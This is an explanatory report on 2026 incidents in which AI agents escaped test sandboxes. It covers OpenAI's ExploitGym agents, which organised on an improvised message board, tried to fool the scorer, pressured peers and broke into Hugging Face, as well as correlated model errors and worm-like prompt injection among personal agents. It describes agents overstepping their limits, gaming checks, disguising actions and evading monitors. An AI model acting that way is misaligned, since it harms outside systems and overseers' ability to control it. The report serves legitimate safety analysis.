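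Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, overstepped its limits in a test run and reported by an American company, Frontier Security. The Next Web (2026) writes that a misconfiguration left the sandbox's outgoing connection open, and that Kimi K3 copied the test's answers from GitHub but did not hack anyone. Frontier Security called this a leak in the sandbox. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, AISI, whose software Frontier Security had used, said responsibility lay with the software's users.

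Counting Google's three companies separately, there are ten cases, and Irregular was involved in nine. Four competing developers, each with its own models, had the same kind of trouble because they used the same tester. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's cases as a problem in the test supply chain rather than four independent model failures. This explains how the agents got online, but not why some stopped when they saw that a target was real and others continued.

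### Three kinds of failure

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping the incidents together. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports the distinction he draws between agents that found a way out, agents that testers had connected to the internet by accident, and agents that had internet access on purpose. The twelve cases divide as follows:

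| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agents broke a barrier | OpenAI agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face |
| People set up the barrier wrongly | Anthropic (four), Google (three), Meta, OpenAI's test with Irregular, Kimi K3 |
| Agents misused access that people had granted | AISI |

Ten of the twelve cases resulted from barriers that were set up wrongly, assuming that Google's cases had the same cause as Irregular's others. This is mixed evidence for the claim that AI is easy to contain. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and it is probably right, since disconnecting a machine is one of the oldest and best understood barriers. Yet expert companies with good reason to keep these machines offline did not, and at Anthropic nobody noticed for about six months. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different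 Stories*, compares this to a school that accepts a vendor's assurance that a tool has no internet access, when only the firewall's settings would show whether that is true.

The ten cases provide little evidence about the strength of a properly set up barrier, because these agents never needed to break one. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence on that point than all the others combined.

Known incidents probably understate how often agents misuse access they are allowed to have, because using that access doesn't necessarily set off an alarm. Willison describes OpenAI agents that had web access for a research exercise and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. Outside researchers reported the activity. Since its own incident, AISI has required staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that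 can block an action as it happens.

Martin thinks the incidents share one failure, which is that nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. AISI is a partial exception because its general monitoring caught the problem, though late.

### From tests to ordinary use

People who use an AI agent at work do not normally tell it to hack something with its safeguards off. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of agents going rogue can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Anthropic has since checked its usual safeguards against the three incidents it first reported. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer would have blocked two. The tests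 therefore overstate the danger from customer products. They are more relevant to work inside AI companies and testing institutes, where staff may run models without those safeguards.

The tasks were also unusual. Besides the AISI runs with the mistaken prompt, two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude could not reach its intended target, and none of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were off limits. Runs like these can show that a model can deceive a stranger to finish a job, but not how often it would when the job is possible and the instructions are clear.

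In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In a test on the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and raised no alarm.

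AISI researchers found something similar when they recreated their incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. This weakens the defence that the agents were merely confused about where they were.

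It is less clear whether newer models behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of a hacking task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. All these tests share a weakness, because they are simulations and a model that recognises this may behave differently from how it would in real use.

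Some evidence comes from ordinary work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These include sandbox escapes and faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use.

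The list can't show how often agents act outside their limits, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise relied mainly on what companies had published. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

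In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overstepped its limits and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if companies applied it.

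## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

The Hugging Face attack is the only one of the twelve cases in which agents broke a barrier, and it involved far more agents than any of the others. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI test took part in breaking into its systems. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

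### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. About 95 per cent of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual hacking filters switched off.

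Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents later discussed with one another. Agents with more time to think were more likely to join the discussion.

All the agents could fetch software from one internal service, and some that were stuck noticed traces of other agents there. Late on 8 July one of them used the service to leave a request for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents, still a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

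Within hours the agents on the board had a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they came to believe that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

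### How good the evidence is

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI allowed the outside investigators to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dates from its last week. The earlier episodes, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were outside their remit, so the detailed account of those comes from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their text. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark it. They took no payment but used free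 access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they considered whether companies would invite outside investigators again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

The amount of material was a bigger difficulty. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent's summary of an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

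The counts of agents and messages are probably sound. The investigators sampled 100 messages at random and could trace 99 to agents in their collection. Their findings about motives and teamwork deserve less trust, because they warn that the analysis may have made the agents look better organised, and their reasoning more innocent, than they really were.

### The attack

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of other agents stopped their other work and joined in. By the afternoon one was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

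According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. Agents that can make this many attempts can get through a barrier that has only a few gaps.

Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. More than 90 per cent joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

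### Delegation, recruiters and rules

The agent that started the board was running low on its computing allowance. On the morning of 9 July a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger allowance, and the first handed over its notes. The second agent became the board's main coordinator. It sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, starting closer to 20 per cent and falling to about 5 per cent by 11 July. Agents often delegated parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into what they called lanes.

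Some experiments could easily crash the agent that ran them or ruin its chance of passing. The coordinator therefore appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing allowance left and talked them into volunteering. When one volunteer tried to put off its experiment by two hours, a recruiter told it that its own score was already lost, that the result could "save hundreds" of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The volunteer reasoned that it would be fair to proceed despite its gut feeling against it, and apparently went ahead. Other agents persuaded another to give up its run even though it still had a very large allowance.

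These sacrifices are the opposite of the free riding in Holmstrom's theory of teams. The investigators saw hardly any free riding. But these agents may have sacrificed less than it seems, because several of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a file or job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, only a file's owner was supposed to replace it. When one file vanished and its owner did not answer, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, which was far too short for anyone to respond.

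Agents also quarrelled, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one complaining that another was blocking its team's queue and had ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically after one had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

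It is unclear how much this organisation achieved. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some goals that no agent could have reached alone, partly because a single agent cannot run an experiment that ends its own run and then use the result. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and much of the coordination may have been a distraction. Several agents made confident but wrong predictions about when their sandboxes would next restart.

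Activity fell sharply on 12 July. At around 01:30 a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the attack's leading coordinators. Such agents usually stop when they run out of computing allowance, but the investigators doubt that so many would have run out at once. They think something outside the agents probably ended the runs, but do not know what. The agents were also losing interest in Hugging Face, because the break-in had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

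Few human organisations lose most of their leaders in a minute, as these agents did. Their message board remained, however, and a later wave of agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the software service.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

The agents had been doing similar things since the spring, and OpenAI's staff had seen some of it.

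| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents gained internet access they were not meant to have | Around this time an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the software service | Responders to an alert traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
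| 4–7 July | Heavy activity crashed the service | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
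| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and made this public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The decision on 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because the responders had already connected the alert to the right test and the right message board two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. But the leaders who handled the crash in July did not grasp what the message board meant. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

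On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security software, and took full control of an underlying machine. The response would be quick for a company, but it was slow compared with the agents. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is a false alarm. It is also working on tools that would stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

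By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version to shut down. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the company had also halted some other training. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The case also shows why Lampson let a confined program call only programs that were trusted or also confined. The agents had no direct route to the internet, but the service that supplied their software did, and it contained previously unknown flaws. OpenAI now concludes that it needs several independent barriers, so that one failure does not let agents escape.

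Better monitoring might have made up for the weak barrier. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the programs using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on the next one. An alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded better than it did in June.

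### Did isolated agents become an organisation?

On one reading of the case, agents that started out isolated formed an organisation within days. They had a division of labour, a main coordinator who inherited a predecessor's notes, rules about ownership, and members who gave up their own chances for the group. If so, anyone who runs many separate agents has to allow for the possibility that they will combine.

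The other reading is that these agents were never independent. Nearly all ran on one model, and all had the same operator, the same software service and the same kind of task, with some tasks identical. Agents understood cryptic messages at once, and the investigators suspect this was because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other.

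The history of the board supports this second reading. OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the service, and two days later the agents had a new one. The research model had been in training while earlier boards existed, and OpenAI found that the model's training had rewarded improvised communication. Deleting the messages did not remove this tendency, which was by then part of the model's weights.

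The investigators' analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check this analysis carefully. If the analysis is roughly right, it is further evidence that the group was less like a company under orders than like a crowd whose members nearly all wanted the same thing.

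Shared causes cannot fully explain the attack, because the agents that never found the board had the same developer, test and software service as those that did, yet they did not attack Hugging Face. Among agents on the board, participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them showed that it could read private data on Hugging Face. Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

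Communication lets many agents use a weakness that only a few of them find. As a made-up example, suppose 20,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a certain weakness. On average four will find it, and the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent. If the agents are isolated, the rest gain nothing from the discovery. If they share a board, every agent that reads it can use the weakness and combine it with whatever the others have found.

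The second reading therefore better explains how the group formed so fast, but the first is right that contact made the group much more dangerous. OpenAI's agents had never met two of the three conditions for independence, because they had one operator and tended to fail in the same way. Only the barrier to communication kept them apart, and it depended on a service they all shared. The case is weaker evidence about agents with different models, different operators and unrelated work.

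### How human staff might have behaved

An employer that put 700 people to work on such an attack would have to worry that some would leak the plan, report it or refuse to take part. A few of OpenAI's agents did refuse, but such scruples rarely changed what the group did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised malicious activity and stayed out of it. OpenAI quotes others that withdrew, and reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea.

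No agent is known to have told a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. One thought reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another thought there was no user to notify and did not look for anyone else. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

Silence on this scale would be surprising among people who decided independently. If each of 700 employees had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the attack, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be less than one in 1,000. If they were so alike that they all made the same decision, the chance of silence would be 99 per cent. Real employees fall somewhere in between, because they share a culture, fear for their jobs and watch what their colleagues do. Copies of one model are probably much closer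 to the second case, so running more of them adds few potential whistleblowers.

The comparison with employees is not entirely fair to the agents. An employee can call a journalist or the police, whereas the agents had no obvious person to tell. An employee also usually knows that attacking another company is a crime punishable by prison. OpenAI could give future agents a way to raise an alarm and train every copy to use it, which would be much harder to do with 700 employees.

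The agents also left a far better record than human conspirators would. Investigators could read the agents' messages to one another and much of the reasoning behind them. But about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some actions that agents had disguised, in what seem to have been small tests. The agents were apparently trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little interest in hiding from people. OpenAI had most of this evidence in its own systems during the attack, but nobody was reading it.

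## Whether separate deployments are independent of one another

OpenAI's agents shared an operator, and most of them shared a model. Deployments elsewhere often have owners who have never heard of one another, but their failures may still be correlated. Suppose there are a million of these deployments, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing badly in a given year.

If the failures are independent, about ten of the million deployments will fail. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 99.995 per cent, but the chance of more than 30 is below one in ten million. If the deployments fail only together, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all million fail, and otherwise none do. As with the forged invoice, correlation leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but makes the worst case far larger. It also makes a spotless record weak evidence of safety, because there would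 normally be no failures before the year in which every deployment failed.

Failures can also spread. Suppose each failure causes R others on average. Ten initial failures then cause 10R more, which cause 10R², and so on. If R is below 1, the total is 10/(1 − R). An R of 0.5 gives 20 failures, 0.9 gives 100 and 0.99 gives 1,000. Small reductions in R matter most when it is close to 1, since cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total. If R is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last, and the spread can continue until it runs out of vulnerable deployments or somebody stops it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical study of AI agents in finance, finds a similar threshold for cascades. It also finds that adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a model they all share.

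### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models can make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, although companies often assume that models from different developers will make different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. On a leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the two wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses.

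Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In a simulation based on the ratings, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, since a weak candidate should do badly everywhere, but if one model underrates a good candidate, the models at other firms are likely to do the same.

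Voting does not remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 90.5 per cent.

People share errors too, so the comparison with people matters more here than the comparison with chance. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that n models are worth:

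n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.39).

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. That comparison favours people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would not count as one. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

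Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a wider gap in forecasting. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, estimated the chances of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3. The models were old ones from GPT-4o's generation, and the human forecasters answered different questions. Even so, both studies suggest that a group of models is less varied than a group of people of the same size.

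A company might hope to catch one developer's errors with another developer's model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 openly released models on the same false claims. If the two models accept falsehoods at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given falsehood is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

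If two models' errors are independent, the chance that both accept a falsehood is p₁p₂, and correlation accounts for the rest of the observed chance. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of falsehoods that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Those figures come from one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, and with another method the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

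A checker from another model family can leave more falsehoods undetected than one from the same family, even when its correlation with the model is lower. Suppose a model accepts 10 per cent of falsehoods. By the formula, a checker from the same family that accepts 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.36, would leave 2.9 per cent of the falsehoods undetected. A checker from another family that accepts 15 per cent, with a correlation of 0.26, would leave 4.3 per cent.

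Correlation matters far more for rare failures than for common ones. Two deployments that each fail once in 100,000 times would both fail once in 10 billion times if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both fail about once in 330,000, which is about 30,000 times as often. Nobody has measured the correlation for failures that rare and serious, and it may be quite different from the correlation for quiz questions.

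The correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail at once. If three models each fail half the time, and the failures of any two are independent, all three might fail together in a quarter of cases or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 per cent). That is about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs predicted, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems. All the models missed the same 12.7 per cent of science questions when they had to write out their own answers, but hardly any when the questions were multiple-choice, perhaps because some model will usually guess right.

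More capable models may also behave more alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Having the same developer made no clear difference. The sample is small, since seven models form only 21 pairs.

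Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which AI traders replaced random ones. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. But when every trader received commentary falsely claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, AI traders made prices less accurate. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline.

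Similar behaviour across deployments is not always harmful. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning the use of one algorithm everywhere through a quick analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop planted in every field. If one model is much more accurate than the rest, using it everywhere may well produce fewer errors. But the remaining errors will tend to occur together across deployments, which is acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for payment errors.

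Most of these studies measured mistakes on questions with known answers, and models may differ more in how readily they break rules. In AISI's test runs, one model took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions, although later simulations found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A second developer's model may be a useful check on misconduct even if it is a poor check on factual errors.

### One update and 8.5 million computers

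Machines can fail together even if nothing passes between them. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software protects other organisations' computers, released a faulty update for Windows. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. About 8.5 million computers crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. They were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. A bug in CrowdStrike's tool for checking such updates had let the faulty one through.

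No computer infected another, so R was zero. Separate ownership gave no protection because each owner had let the same supplier update its computers. Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) states that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

The damage was limited because not all computers ran the same operating system. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, so they kept working. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

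A developer that hosts an AI model on servers it controls could cause a similar failure by changing the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes dependence on a handful of developers as a single point of failure. It adds that if a developer withdrew a popular model, the risks of many businesses could change at once. The paper also finds that a developer may offer several families of model with different weaknesses, which gives some protection.

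A bad change to a hosted model would probably be quicker to reverse than CrowdStrike's faulty update, since the developer could restore the old version for everyone. But that wouldn't undo payments and messages that agents had already sent. CrowdStrike's product was itself a safeguard, and shared safeguards for AI could fail in the same way. If thousands of companies rely on one automatic reviewer, a bad update to it could leave all their agents unprotected, or halt them, on the same day.

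### Personal agents linked by email and chat

Deployments that seem separate may also be able to reach one another. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) starts from the shared software cache that OpenAI's sandboxed agents used as a message board. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks what would happen if email, Slack, shared documents or WhatsApp replaced the cache, and people's personal agents replaced the test runs. In a passage that Willison quotes, he answers that these are "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

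A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Green's version has two parts, a text that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the text to other agents. He notes that OpenAI has shown models passing on self-replicating prompt injections, but that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

Such agents are already common. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that suggests ideas and helps people meet their goals without waiting for instructions. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people sent it at least one request a week, according to an internal figure reported in The Information's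 *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

*ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists connecting Muse to email and calendars among its popular uses. It also reports that Meta is building capacity for more than a billion people. Muse has a secure virtual machine intended to protect users' data, but an email account the user has connected is a permitted route in and out.

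OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, became available on its $20-a-month plan in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that work across a user's apps, and says they are on by default for large business customers. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can now sign in to websites. Users in the United States can also have purchases completed in ChatGPT, but only if they approve them.

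Whether a worm would spread among these agents depends on R, roughly the number of agents each hijacked agent reaches multiplied by the chance that each one obeys. Suppose an agent writes to 100 others. At the 0.1 per cent success rate of single attacks in Anthropic's tests, R would be 0.1, and the outbreak would soon die out. But that rate is an average over many attacks, whereas a worm repeats one message. If somebody found a message that worked on 2 per cent of agents, R would be 2. A message that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, so correlated errors can increase the spread as well as the number of initial failures.

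One weakness of Green's comparison is that OpenAI's agents had similar tasks and a common reason to cooperate, while personal agents work for people who want different things. These different aims make personal agents less likely to organise spontaneously, but they offer less protection against a worm, because a hijacked agent only has to follow the worm's text, whatever its user wanted. Email and chat companies might be able to recognise and block a repeated message, though perhaps not if each agent reworded it.

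The people who could stop an outbreak depend on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

| Who governs the agents | What can limit a failure that spreads |
|---|---|
| One organisation governs all of them | It can change their permissions or stop them all |
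| Several organisations follow shared rules | Each controls its own agents, and the shared platform can set quotas, delay transactions or pause trading |
| Nobody has authority over all of them | Each organisation can restrict its own agents and treat all others as possibly hostile |

An organisation may move into the last situation without meaning to. If a customer uses a personal agent to contact the organisation's customer service agent, the organisation's agent is talking to one it does not govern. Reid and colleagues found in their consultations that businesses rarely connect several agents on purpose, which probably keeps R low for now, but customers' personal agents could create those connections.

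### What separation achieves

Separation limits the damage from each failure, even if every deployment fails. A million agents that can each spend at most $100 can spend at most $100 million in total, compared with $10 billion if each can spend $10,000. Correlation changes how many agents fail at once but does not raise these caps, so limiting the damage each agent can do is probably the most dependable benefit of keeping deployments apart.

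The caps are less reassuring when many small acts affect the same thing. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier of insurance or energy. That supplier then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next one. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they can destabilise a market. Limits on individual agents cannot prevent this, so somebody has to monitor their combined effect.

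Having different owners helps because they choose different settings, and one may notice a fault in time to warn the others. But there may be fewer owners than it seems. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human owners, roughly one for every 90 agents. Separate owners may also share a supplier, as the AI developers did when they all used Irregular to test their models.

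*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that rival companies' agents may even converge on the same strategy without any agreement between the companies. The paper contrasts this with people, whose correlated behaviour it calls "always intentional". That is an overstatement, since depositors can start a bank run without conspiring, but agents can react faster than depositors.

Using a variety of models protects best against a fault that only one of them has, just as Linux and macOS machines kept running when CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed Windows machines. The studies of shared errors suggest that variety protects much less against mistakes common to all models. It may be most valuable against a worm. Suppose a worm has an R of 1.6 when every agent runs on the same model. If half of the agents ran on models that did not pass it on, R would fall to 0.8 and the outbreak would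 die out. To get this variety, an operator has to test and maintain several models, some of them less accurate than the best.

### Stopping hosted models and recalling open ones

The developer of a hosted model can stop every deployment of it by refusing requests, while a customer can stop only its own deployments. The developer's ability to stop them all is valuable in an emergency, but it exists because every deployment depends on one company, and that dependence also means a bad update could reach them all.

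Using the off switch would itself cause many deployments to fail at once. If hospitals and insurers relied on the model, the developer would have to weigh the harm from leaving it on against the harm from turning it off, probably in a hurry. The developer would also need to know everywhere the model was running, which OpenAI did not know when it shut down its research models.

No such switch exists for a model whose developer has released the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them and run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original, publish a corrected version or withdraw the licence, but this doesn't change the copies that other people hold. A cloud company can stop the copies it finds on its own servers. Recalling every copy, however, would mean finding every owner and persuading or forcing each one to delete the file, which is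 a task for institutional control. The recall would fail if even one copy stayed hidden.

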